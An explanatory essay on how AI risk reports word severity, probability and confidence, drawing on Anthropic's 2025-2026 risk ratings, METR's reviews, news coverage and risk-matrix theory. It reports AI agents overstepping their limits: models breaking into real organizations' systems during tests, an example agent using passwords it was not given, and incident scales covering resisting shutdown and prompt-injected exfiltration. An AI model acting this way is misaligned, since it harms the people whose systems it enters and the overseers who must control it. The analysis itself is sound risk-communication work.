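# Communicating uncertainty in severity judgments about dangerous AI behaviors

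## What severity, probability and confidence mean in a risk rating

Companies that build advanced AI models, government institutes and independent testers test these models for dangerous behavior and publish severity ratings such as "very low risk" or "critical capability". Other people rely on these ratings to decide whether to release a model, what safeguards it needs and how to regulate it. A rating combines several judgments into a word or a score, and some of those judgments rest on much better evidence than others. Intelligence agencies, climate scientists and safety engineers have dealt with this problem for decades, and most of the vocabulary for describing it comes from them.

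An invented finding will serve as the example. A company tests an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, on routine office work. In 3 of 1,000 test runs the agent comes across a password that nobody gave it and uses the password to enter a system it had no permission to enter. (Real cases exist: Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, assessed four incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems.) The assessor, meaning whoever has to rate the finding, faces four questions:

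- How bad is the behavior itself?
- How often will it occur once customers use the agent?
- How bad is the worst result that could plausibly follow?
- How sure is the assessor of each of these answers?

The count of 3 in 1,000 doesn't determine any of them. Perhaps the agent only read a shared calendar in all three runs, and no harm followed. The assessor may still call the behavior serious, because an agent that ignores the limits of its permission could do so again where more is at stake. The worst plausible result depends on what such passwords give access to in a real office, which could be the payroll.

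Severity is how bad an outcome would be if it happened, regardless of how likely it is. Test results often don't show severity. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a survey of 210 standard test sets for AI safety, found that 79% relied mainly or wholly on pass-fail rates and that only 36 distinguished levels of harm. An assessor using a test that doesn't distinguish levels of harm needs another source for the severity rating.

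Probability is how likely a defined outcome is within a stated period and setting, so it depends on how the outcome is defined. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) illustrates this with a weather forecast. A 40% chance of rain could mean that it rains at some point on 40% of such days, or that it will rain for about 40% of the day, in which case some rain is nearly certain. The agent's 0.3% is a rate per run. If every run carried the same independent chance, the probability of at least one such act in a year would be 1 − 0.997^100, or about 26%, for a customer with 100 runs and about 95% for a customer with 1,000. Real runs would not be independent, since the acts would cluster among customers who leave passwords unsecured. Both 0.3% and 95% accurately describe the same agent, and a company that may choose between them has a reason to prefer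 the smaller. Gasiola and colleagues call this kind of choice "risk hacking" and suggest requiring estimates under more than one interpretation.

### Expected harm

Most official definitions of risk combine probability and severity, including those in the EU's AI Act and ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international standard for product safety. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) contrasts Guide 51 with the more general ISO 31000, which defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, including good effects. The narrower, harm-centered definition is the useful one for dangerous AI behavior.

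The simplest way to combine severity and probability is to multiply them. Expected harm is the probability of each outcome times the harm it would do, summed over the possible outcomes. Suppose the assessor considers two results of the password habit for one customer over one year. There is a 20% chance that the agent opens private files, which would cost €10,000 to put right, and a 1% chance that it exposes customer records, which would cost €2 million.

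Expected harm = (0.20 × €10,000) + (0.01 × €2,000,000) = €2,000 + €20,000 = €22,000

Ten elevenths of the total comes from exposure of the records, which will probably never happen and whose probability is the number the assessor is least able to check. If the true chance of exposure is 3%, the total rises to €62,000, whereas tripling the 20% figure would raise it only to €26,000.

Expected harm can also hide differences in severity. A 10% chance of losing €100,000 and a one-in-100,000 chance of losing €1 billion both come to €10,000, yet few people would treat them alike. Gasiola and colleagues warn that a rule using expected harm alone could put extreme but improbable harms in the lowest risk class. They read the AI Act as putting severity first. For instance, the Act's ban on live biometric identification by police in public spaces has exceptions but does not depend on any estimate of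 how often the harm would occur. Similarly, *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) encouraged the UN climate panel's report writers to describe unlikely extremes along with the central estimate, because improbable outcomes can have very large effects.

Different harms can also be hard to measure in the same unit. Money works as a measure of stolen funds, but poorly for harm to free expression or the rule of law. In its impact assessment of the AI Act, the European Commission conceded that it could not put a monetary value on effects on fundamental rights. Expected harm is therefore a useful summary when the harms share a unit, but even then readers need the probability and severity stated separately.

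### Chance variation and missing knowledge

The assessor can be unsure of the 0.3% for two quite different reasons.

One source of uncertainty is chance variation. Another 1,000 runs of the same test might produce one case, or six. A standard 95% interval, roughly the range of underlying rates that fit the count reasonably well, runs from 0.06% to 0.9%. If the company made 10,000 runs and found 30 cases, the interval would shrink to about 0.2% to 0.43%. More runs reduce this kind of uncertainty, but they do not make any single run predictable. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026) notes that more data can improve the estimate of a probability while the underlying variability remains.

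The other reason is missing knowledge. The test took place in a mock office, and nobody may know how closely it resembles customers' offices, which may hold more or fewer stray passwords. Ziosi and colleagues also note that testers may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than later users will, and that small differences in the wording of a task can change the result. A million more runs in the mock office would measure the rate there very precisely but would not supply any of this missing knowledge.

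Physicists have long distinguished statistical uncertainty, which falls as data accumulate, from systematic uncertainty, which persists even with infinite data unless someone corrects the faulty assumption (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026). Their paper, *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, classifies a mismatch between the conditions of training and the conditions of use as systematic, and a mismatch between the test office and a real office is the same kind of problem. Resolving it usually takes data from the new setting or expert knowledge of that setting. For the password finding, that could mean logs from a small trial with real customers, or an explanation of why the agent reached for the password.

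The technical literature divides uncertainty differently, into aleatory and epistemic. Aleatory uncertainty is pure chance, which no amount of data removes. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge, and in this usage it includes an imprecise estimate of a rate from too few runs. Someone planning the next month of testing mainly needs to know whether more of the same runs would help.

A lack of data can also make a system look safe. If probability strictly means observed frequency, a harm that nobody has yet observed has a probability of zero, and Gasiola and colleagues point out that this rewards a company for collecting little data. A Bayesian assessor, who starts from a prior estimate and updates it as evidence arrives, would keep the probability above zero.

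### Two judgments of 5%

Suppose two assessors each put the chance of a security incident within a year at 5%. One checked the records of 5,000 comparable deployments and found incidents in 250. The other is guessing about a new kind of agent with no track record. If the incidents would be equally bad, both estimates imply the same expected harm.

Now 20 new deployments come in, and 3 of them have incidents. The first assessor adds them to the existing data and gets 253 incidents in 5,020 deployments, which is still 5.0%. If the second assessor's guess deserves about as much weight as 20 observed cases with one incident among them, her estimate doubles from 5% to 10%, or 4 in 40.

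This difference is in confidence, which means how well the evidence supports a judgment and therefore how easily new evidence could change it. Confidence depends on the relevance of the cases as well as their number. If the 5,000 deployments all involved older and weaker agents, the first assessor should be much less confident in the 5% estimate.

Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, draw the same distinction for intelligence work. A 50% forecast for an election may come from a rigorous study that shows an even race, or from an analyst who has not looked into the race at all. Different probabilities can also be equally well founded, such as the one-in-two chance that a card from a shuffled deck is black and the one-in-thirteen chance that it is an ace. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019), in *Communicating uncertainty about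 facts, numbers and science*, give the example of someone who flips a coin and covers it. The probability of heads is one half, but if the coin came from a trickster it may have two heads, and that doubt concerns the whole basis for saying one half.

Friedman and Zeckhauser split confidence into three parts: how reliable the available evidence is, how widely reasonable people could differ, and how far new information would shift the judgment. An estimate that is weak on one part is usually weak on the others, but not always. For example, any estimate of the chance of a war between the United States and China by 2030 rests largely on speculation, yet more study would probably not change it much in the time available. An assessor asked about a distant AI catastrophe may be in the same position, and should then state which part is weak.

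Confidence in a probability estimate matters a great deal when decision makers can wait, as they often can, because it affects how likely the estimate is to change. Classical decision theory gives confidence no role when someone only wants to maximize the expected result of a single immediate choice, and Friedman and Zeckhauser accept that point. In the autumn of 2010, when officials first told President Obama that Osama bin Laden might be living in a compound in Abbottabad, Obama asked for more intelligence. By the spring, there were no feasible ways left to get it. Estimates still ranged from 30 or 40% up to 95%, according to *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2015), and Obama ordered the raid. A company with a new model faces a similar choice. If another month of tests could move a 5% estimate to 1% or to 20%, the tests may well be worth the delay.

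Confidence also affects what a decision maker can justify to others. In 2007 American analysts were virtually certain that a building in the Syrian desert belonged to a nuclear weapons program, but they could not find the program's other parts. The director of the CIA therefore told President Bush that confidence in the judgment was low, and Bush declined to strike.

Some institutions have rules for keeping confidence separate from probability. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, forbids US intelligence analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. Senior readers had found the mixture confusing, according to the National Intelligence University. For the climate panel, Mastrandrea and colleagues based confidence on the evidence and the agreement among experts, and told authors not to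 treat it as a probability. AI risk ratings can still combine the two in one word. Anthropic raised its label for catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" in 2026, citing increased uncertainty. A reader who saw only the label could not tell whether the risk had grown or Anthropic had become less certain about it.

Low confidence doesn't mean the assessor did poor work. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) note in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* that a sound assessment based on poor data can be better than one with good data and hidden assumptions. An assessor can also be highly confident and wrong. Assessors are well calibrated if, for example, the events they judge 5% likely happen about one time in twenty, and only a track record can show whether they do.

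### The documents and their readers

Three kinds of assessment produce most of the ratings. A dangerous-capability test checks whether a model can do something that would make a grave harm easier, such as guiding a novice through the laboratory work for a biological weapon. An alignment assessment examines what a model tends to do without being told to, including whether it deceives people or exceeds its permissions. A risk report combines such results with scenarios of harm and the safeguards in place, and uses them to support a judgment of the overall risk.

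The boundaries are fairly firm in practice. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an account of testing methods by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, does not cover model alignment. Anthropic's system card, or technical description, for its model Claude Mythos Preview has separate parts for capability tests and an alignment assessment. Anthropic also published a risk report on the model, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), with sections on the threat model, the method and the evidence. The password finding belongs in an alignment assessment. A capability test would cover how much damage the agent could do once inside, and only a risk report would need to estimate how often that will happen among customers. Ziosi and colleagues stress that capability results alone cannot express risk, though companies often act on them directly.

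Company leaders use ratings to decide whether to release a model, delay it or add safeguards. They need to know what further testing might change, since they can order it. At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governing body, must approve a risk report if the case for going ahead rests partly on how little the model adds to existing risk, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research center.

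Regulators often depend on a company's own judgment when they decide which legal duties apply and whether its case for release is good enough. Under the AI Act, a provider whose product falls in a listed high-risk area can argue that the product poses no significant risk and so avoid the stricter rules. If the provider gives the risk as a percentage, the regulator has to check how the provider defined the harm and the time period to interpret that figure.

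Outside reviewers need to see the evidence itself to decide whether it supports the rating. According to Anthropic's list of policy changes, the company's trust has been able to request such a review of its risk reports since April 2026. Reviewers' independence is a weak point across the field. Ziosi and colleagues report that in many audits treated as external, the developer chooses the assessor, pays for the work and may be able to block publication of bad results.

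The public decides whether to use these systems and what rules to demand of governments. The password finding matters directly to a small business owner who is thinking of giving an agent access to the company's accounts, but the owner is unlikely to open a risk report and will probably see only the label.

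## How AI risk reports word their ratings today

Between October 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic repeatedly rated the risk that one of its models, acting on its own and against its developers' intentions, would contribute to a catastrophe. The rating rose one step, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic explained why, and journalists then explained the change to the public, so the case shows both how a company words such a judgment and how readers interpret it.

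### From "very low" to "low"

The first report in the series, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned autonomous actions that contribute substantially to later catastrophes. A misaligned model works toward something its developers did not intend. It could contribute substantially to a catastrophe without causing it directly, for example by quietly weakening the research meant to keep later models safe.

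The rating in Anthropic's Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report describes fairly well what could go wrong, but it doesn't give a probability for "very low." According to *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, Anthropic meant that its models "do not pose a significant risk" of the actions described in the rating, but "significant" has no number attached either.

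In February 2026 Anthropic called the risk from its model Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". In April it called the risk from Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model, "very low, but higher than for previous models", keeping the same label even though the risk had risen. In June the system card for the next models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, gave the alignment risk as "low" in the summary and "very low" in the body, an error that someone reading only the summary could not have noticed. Anthropic corrected the summary on June 25.

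Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August, which covers the state of risk up to July 15, raised the label to "low". Anthropic attributed the change to recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests, but added that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", as quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). In the system card for a later model, Fable 5.1, Anthropic kept the new label and attributed it to "increased uncertainty".

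Anthropic had disclosed three incidents on July 30, two weeks before the report came out. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), an outside partner had built the tests, and the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had left them connected to the internet, and they broke into the systems of real organizations. A fourth incident turned up in August because the first search had missed some of the transcripts.

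The name of the threat also changed, from "sabotage" in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of February to "misalignment in high-stakes settings" in August. Ratings are only comparable if they apply to the same outcome, so anyone who tracks them over time has to check the definitions as well as the words "low" and "very low".

### One label for risk and doubt

Anthropic kept the label in April even though it thought the risk had risen, and raised it in August even though it thought its arguments probably still held. Two different arguments could justify the August change, and they are easy to confuse.

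One defense is plain arithmetic. Suppose an assessor has an argument that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 0.01%, but if the argument has a serious hole in it, the chance is 1%. (The figures are invented.) The overall probability then depends on how likely the argument is to be sound:

- 99% likely to be sound: (0.99 × 0.01%) + (0.01 × 1%) ≈ 0.02%
- 90% likely to be sound: (0.90 × 0.01%) + (0.10 × 1%) ≈ 0.11%

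The probability has risen more than fivefold, although the assessor still thinks the argument is very probably right. Doubt about a tiny probability usually raises it, because it has little room to fall. On this view, a rating that rises because of uncertainty is correct.

The incidents did give a reason to doubt Anthropic's argument, part of which is that the company would notice if a model were going badly wrong. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August document, Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic had noticed the break-ins only after events at OpenAI led it to review old transcripts.

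The other defense is that the assessor should publish the next label up as a precaution, even though their best estimate is still "very low". Anthropic's remark that its arguments probably still supported "very low" seems closer to this defense. It is a good defense, because understating a catastrophic risk would be far worse than overstating it, and a company that rates its own products has an obvious temptation to round down. Many readers will also see only the label, so they won't learn of any doubt it leaves out. Mowshowitz strongly agreed with the move to "low" and wrote that he would want it even if he broadly accepted all of Anthropic's claims.

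He also noticed that the precaution may have been unnecessary. One of the report's eight main claims is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, such as someone planting harmful behavior through the training data, is "low". If the overall rating includes that risk, it cannot be lower than "low" even without the precaution.

Nobody can separate a merged label back into its parts. This also matters when deciding whether to lower the rating again, because either better evidence or better safeguards could justify a return to "very low", and the label doesn't show which is missing. Anthropic's staff seem to have seen this problem. The company had its model Claude review the draft with access to internal documents, and according to that review, quoted by The Next Web, the decision to raise the label "was genuinely contested inside the company".

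Anthropic expressed doubt differently in the August report's section on automated research and development (R&D), the danger that AI systems speed up AI research so much that people lose control of the pace. It judged that its models had not yet reached its threshold for this, but wrote that it was "less confident in this assessment than we were in prior risk reports" (quoted in Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026), because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in ability. This tells readers what the judgment is, that Anthropic has become less sure of it, and why. Anthropic could have worded the misalignment rating the same way, as "very low, but we are less sure of this than in February".

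Anthropic retroactively changed a third rating, its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February, from "very low" to "low". The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms, where about 50,000 people generated some 133 million exchanges. Anthropic raised the rating even though it searched the exchanges and found no clearly concerning misuse. The February assessment had not considered these platforms. Anthropic added that the discovery made other undiscovered faults of this kind more likely. That seems right, because the "very low" rating had appeared to cover the whole system when it covered only the parts that somebody had checked.

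### How news outlets reported the change

Axios wrote that the most serious risks were "still low" but "not as low as the last time", under a headline about Anthropic seeing AI risks rise. The article describes the label fairly and mentions the cybersecurity incidents as the cause, but a reader would conclude that the danger had grown and would not learn that Anthropic thought its old arguments probably still held.

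The Next Web did report this, but it made a different mistake when it wrote that Anthropic "raised the number to reflect uncertainty, not new evidence". There was no number, and the incidents were new evidence about how far Anthropic could trust its own argument and, less directly, about whether a catastrophe was coming.

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) wrongly described the raised rating as covering "smaller hazards" rather than catastrophic ones such as biological weapons. Anthropic's rating is for catastrophic harm. The error matters because even a low chance of a catastrophe might be news, unlike a low chance of a small hazard. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) repeated the mistake in summarizing SiliconANGLE's article.

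Sources written for specialists also made mistakes. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for people who work in computer security, described the threat models as having "moved up in severity", though Anthropic had not said that a catastrophe would be worse than before. *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, linked the rating to Anthropic's unreleased "Model 2", which it said the company was holding back because of concerns about misalignment and cybersecurity. Anthropic had told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions that it never meant to release.

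So within a few days, readers could read that the danger had grown, that only the uncertainty had grown, that the hazards were small, or that they had become more severe. Some of this variation came from journalists rushing through a 186-page document. But journalists also have to decide what kind of quantity a one-word label describes, and these journalists decided differently.

### Whether the words stand for numbers

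The August report's headings use the probability terms "very unlikely", "unlikely", "somewhat unlikely", "somewhat likely" and "likely", and rate expected harm as "low". Intelligence agencies and the UN climate panel publish numeric ranges for such words. Anthropic's report has a section of definitions, which Mowshowitz goes through term by term, covering what counts as misalignment and when it is pervasive, severe or known. None of the definitions he discusses gives a numeric range for a probability word.

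Anthropic reports risk in words, although it defines risk as a quantity that could in principle be calculated. According to Mowshowitz, this quantity is the total expected catastrophic harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Each part of the total is a probability multiplied by an amount of harm and by the fraction that gets past the safeguards. He accepts this as bookkeeping but says he doesn't know how anybody would calculate the total.

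Without ranges, it is hard to check how the judgments fit together. For example, the report rates severe misalignment that appears across many situations and that Anthropic has not discovered as "very unlikely". The headings of the four supporting claims call such misalignment "unlikely" twice and "somewhat unlikely" twice. Several moderate pieces of evidence can support a strong conclusion if they are reasonably independent. How strong depends on what "somewhat unlikely" means, which one reader may take as 20% and another as 40%.

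The final label has the same problem, with more at stake. "Low" might mean a 0.01% chance of catastrophe or a 1% chance. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, the expected loss is 100 lives in the first case and 10,000 in the second. Someone could sensibly accept the first risk and refuse the second, yet "low" would fit both. Anthropic may not be able to give a precise figure honestly, but even a wide range would show whether 1% is included.

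### METR's verdicts on the ratings

An outside reviewer can agree with a risk rating but find the argument for it poor, as METR has done more than once. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but found some of the supporting claims weak. It agreed partly because the model's first weeks of public use had passed without a major incident.

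The fourth break-in that Anthropic found in August complicates that last point. It dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. It happened in a test rather than in public use, so it doesn't overturn METR's verdict, but it does show that having no known incidents is reassuring only if the search for them was thorough.

METR was blunter about the section on automated R&D in Anthropic's February report, where Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR agreed with that conclusion but wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Among other things, Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey, counted one missing answer as a "no", and overlooked that AI might greatly speed up research before fully automating it. With only the evidence in the report, METR would probably have disagreed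 with the rating. It agreed because of its own tests of the model and because there was no public report that the model had automated an important field. METR kept its criticism in the May 2026 update, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

In this review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk is very low but rejected Anthropic's reasons for being confident in that estimate. Reporting only that "METR agrees that the risk is very low" would be accurate but misleading, because the reasons matter more than the estimate to a reader deciding how far to trust the company's next rating.

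By November the question was harder to settle. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". These findings are compatible because a company sets an early-warning threshold well short of the danger so that it has time to react. But crossing the threshold has its own consequences, and a "low risk" rating doesn't show whether a model has crossed it.

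Unlike "low", this threshold includes a number. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold, drawing on Anthropic's policy. Anthropic meets it when it observes or expects progress in AI capabilities at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, provided that automated research is a plausible cause. Because of the number, readers can see how differently people can word nearly the same estimate.

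In the public version of the August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was more hesitant in the confidential version, where its central estimate was just under two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the confidential figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

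"Not yet by a factor of 2" is true of both 1.97 and 1.2. Readers can learn from it whether Anthropic has crossed the line, but not how close the line is, which they need to know to judge how easily the answer could change.

By autumn the wording had shifted again. Cotra reports that Anthropic told investors in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thought that Anthropic had already crossed it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate for October that capabilities were advancing at about twice the earlier rate, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3. If two is the median, the odds that the rate has more than doubled are about even. "Plausible", "imminently" and "not yet" all suggest something other than even odds, and the range also shows how uncertain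 the estimate is.

Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence behind these ratings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know where they have to take METR's word.

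METR is similarly open when its reviews are less thorough. At the top of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state that they worked only from Anthropic's internal report and that their review is "relatively lightweight". They add that Anthropic had the right to veto publication but removed nothing. These details help readers more than an adjective such as "independent" because they show how much the reviewers could find out.

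### Other companies, institutes and regulators

METR has also assessed several companies at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which concerns "rogue deployment", meaning AI agents operating inside a company without its permission or control. The report covers agents that the companies used internally from February 16 to March 16. Because the period and setting are fixed, assessors can later ask the same question again and compare the answers.

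OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) rates models by what they can do, using two levels. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and one with "Critical" capability could open up unprecedented new routes. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which is much more definite than the word "catastrophic" by itself. A model either reaches a level or doesn't, and the levels include no estimate of how likely a disaster is.

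OpenAI's uncertainty therefore arises when it decides where to place a model. In July 2025 it treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology as a precaution, while saying that it had no definitive evidence that the model met the definition. In August 2026 it was slowing the release of its model Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios. A single label does no harm when choosing safeguards, which may be the same whether OpenAI has seen a capability or just cannot rule it out. But a regulator who wants to know what the model can do needs to know which is true. OpenAI's explanation of the ChatGPT agent rating made this distinction, which would be lost in a table that listed the model as "High".

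Google DeepMind has a separate way to signal doubt. Its Frontier Safety Framework describes "critical capability levels", at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. Testers set an alert threshold below each level. In 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for one of the cyber levels without reaching the level itself, and that a later version might reach it within months. Readers learn that the model is below the level but near it, which is close to what METR wanted from Anthropic's "not yet".

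In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, described an incident in its own testing without relying on a risk label. The title of its report uses the phrase "unsanctioned agent behaviour". Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 test runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations. Readers can use this count to estimate the chance variation themselves. With 43 runs, the underlying rate could reasonably lie anywhere from about 11% to 35%. The rate among ordinary customers could be far lower, because the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models were off.

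The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews the evidence on each kind of risk and describes the gaps in it. It does not rate individual models, so it is more useful to governments deciding what research to fund than to someone who must soon make a decision about one model.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, largely lets companies choose how to word their risk ratings. Companies that sign the part on safety and security agree to estimate the probability and severity of harm from the most serious risks, in numbers or in words. The code's examples include a single word such as "moderate", a pairing such as "unlikely" with "high" impact, and a percentage range next to a range of damage in euros. When deciding whether a risk is acceptable, companies must also leave a safety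 margin that allows for uncertainty in the assessment, including how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. That accuracy is hard for a company to judge if it has kept no record of its earlier ratings and how they turned out.

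## Defining the outcome and the severity scale before rating

The EU code accepts "moderate" as a risk estimate, but nobody can check that estimate afterwards because it doesn't name an event that either happens or doesn't. An assessor should therefore begin by writing down an outcome that a stranger could check. In *Warnings based on risk matrices*, Taggart and Wilke (2025) use the example of a heavy-rain warning service in Sydney, where the outcome is more than 100 millimeters within 24 hours, which anyone can check with a rain gauge. They warn that without such definitions, two forecasters with identical views of the weather could issue different warnings.

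### Rewriting a vague rating

Suppose the company whose office agent used stray passwords in 3 of 1,000 test runs publishes the sentence "The risk of harmful unauthorized access is low." A checkable version, with invented figures, might read:

> In the first 12 months after release, about 1% of customers who connect the agent to their email and shared files will have an incident in which the agent enters a system without permission and exposes the personal records of at least 100 people. We will count incidents from customers' breach notices.

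This would be an improvement even if the company left out the 1% and kept the word "low", because readers would know what "low" applied to. The last sentence matters too, because some customers will never notice an exposure. A count of breach notices will therefore be below the true figure, and readers can allow for that only if they know how the company counts.

The denominator here is one customer over one year, which suits someone deciding whether to buy the agent. A regulator cares more about the total. With 10,000 such customers, the same 1% means about 100 exposures a year, so the company should give both figures.

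The company also has to say whether the risk is absolute or added to what exists anyway, since offices leaked records long before they had AI agents. If a human assistant with the same access would cause such an exposure at 0.8% of customers a year, an agent with a 1% rate adds 0.2 percentage points if it replaces the assistant and nearly the whole 1% if it works alongside the assistant. For biological risk, testers often measure how much a model helps compared with an internet search, as Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) describe in *Risk Tiers*, their account of an expert meeting at Oxford. If every company compares its new model with the models already on sale, each release may add very little risk while the total keeps growing, so an assessor who reports the added risk should also report the absolute risk.

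### Building a severity scale

The simplest severity scale is a list of ordered labels, such as "minor", "moderate" and "critical". With labels alone, each rater has to decide what "moderate" means, so good scales tie each label to an anchor, which is a concrete example or quantity. Britain's National Health Service has criteria that rate an event as low severity if it lengthens a hospital stay by 1 to 3 days, medium if by 4 to 15 days, and high if by more than 15 days. The very high category includes death. OpenAI also uses a quantitative anchor, defining severe harm in casualties and dollars.

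Some harms cannot be tied to a quantity. Caputo and colleagues note that the severity of losing control of an AI system is hard to estimate because the possible outcomes vary so much. For such cases, they suggest basing the scale on a harmful scenario that the assessor describes in advance. The top level means that the whole scenario has occurred, and lower levels mean that parts of it have.

Test findings pose a different difficulty because often nobody has been harmed, so some testers grade the conduct itself. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades agents in tests where an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads. Its seven levels run from L0, where the agent does only what its user asked, to L6, where, for example, it sends content to an outside address and then deletes the record of sending it. The grade depends on the worst action the agent took. With one defense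 in place, a pass-fail count recorded no successful attacks, but the severity scale showed that the agent had still acted outside the scope of its task.

*Documented AI Agent Incidents* uses four tiers based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The top tier is for agents that resist an active investigation or a shutdown. A scale like this can rank incidents very differently from a scale of harm. An agent that wipes a customer's database by mistake, within its permissions, does great harm but would be easy to catch. Switching off the logs before reading a harmless file does no harm, but it is more worrying behavior. A report that calls a behavior "severe" has to make clear which kind of scale it means.

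Many automated tests use scores from 1 to 10. In *Bloom*, a testing tool from Anthropic, a language model reads each test transcript and scores how strongly the tested model showed a given behavior. The main result is the share of transcripts that score 7 or higher (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025). A 9 for flattery and a 9 for sabotage both mean that the behavior was unmistakable, but not that the two are equally harmful.

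People may also be tempted to average numbered levels, which most severity scales do not support. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026), which analyzes 1,498 incidents in a database from MIT, treats the severity ratings as ordinal, meaning that level 4 is worse than level 3 by an unknown amount. Suppose level 3 stands for ten deaths, level 4 for a hundred and level 5 for a thousand. Averaging the ratings of a level 3 incident and a level 5 incident gives level 4, or a hundred deaths, but the average number of deaths is 505.

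### Risk matrices

Many organizations combine severity and likelihood in a risk matrix, a grid with one on each axis and a color or priority in each cell. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that such a grid can rank risks in the wrong order. A four-cell matrix might split probability at 50% and losses, which can reach €1 million, at €500,000. A risk is then low if it is low on both axes, high if it is high on both, and medium otherwise.

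- Risk A is a 45% chance of losing €450,000. The matrix rates it low, and its expected harm is €202,500.
- Risk B is a 90% chance of losing €100,000. The matrix rates it medium, and its expected harm is €90,000.

Anyone who follows the matrix deals with B first, though A is more than twice as large.

More cells make the errors smaller but cannot remove them. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains why. If two risks have the same expected harm, the more severe one must be less likely, so risks with equal expected harm lie along a downward-sloping curve on the grid. Because the cell edges are horizontal and vertical, these curves cut through cells of different colors, and near a border some risks in the higher-rated cell have less expected harm than some in the lower-rated one.

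The matrix does worst when severe outcomes are rare and mild ones common. For example, suppose both axes run from 0 to 1 and are split at 0.5, and probability and severity always add up to 0.75. Every risk in the low cell then has an expected harm above 0.125, and every risk in the medium cells has one below 0.125. The matrix gets every comparison between low and medium backwards, which is worse than tossing a coin. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, point out that this pattern is to be expected wherever safety work has made the worst outcomes rare. AI agents probably fit it too, since they overstep their permissions in small ways far more often than they cause disasters.

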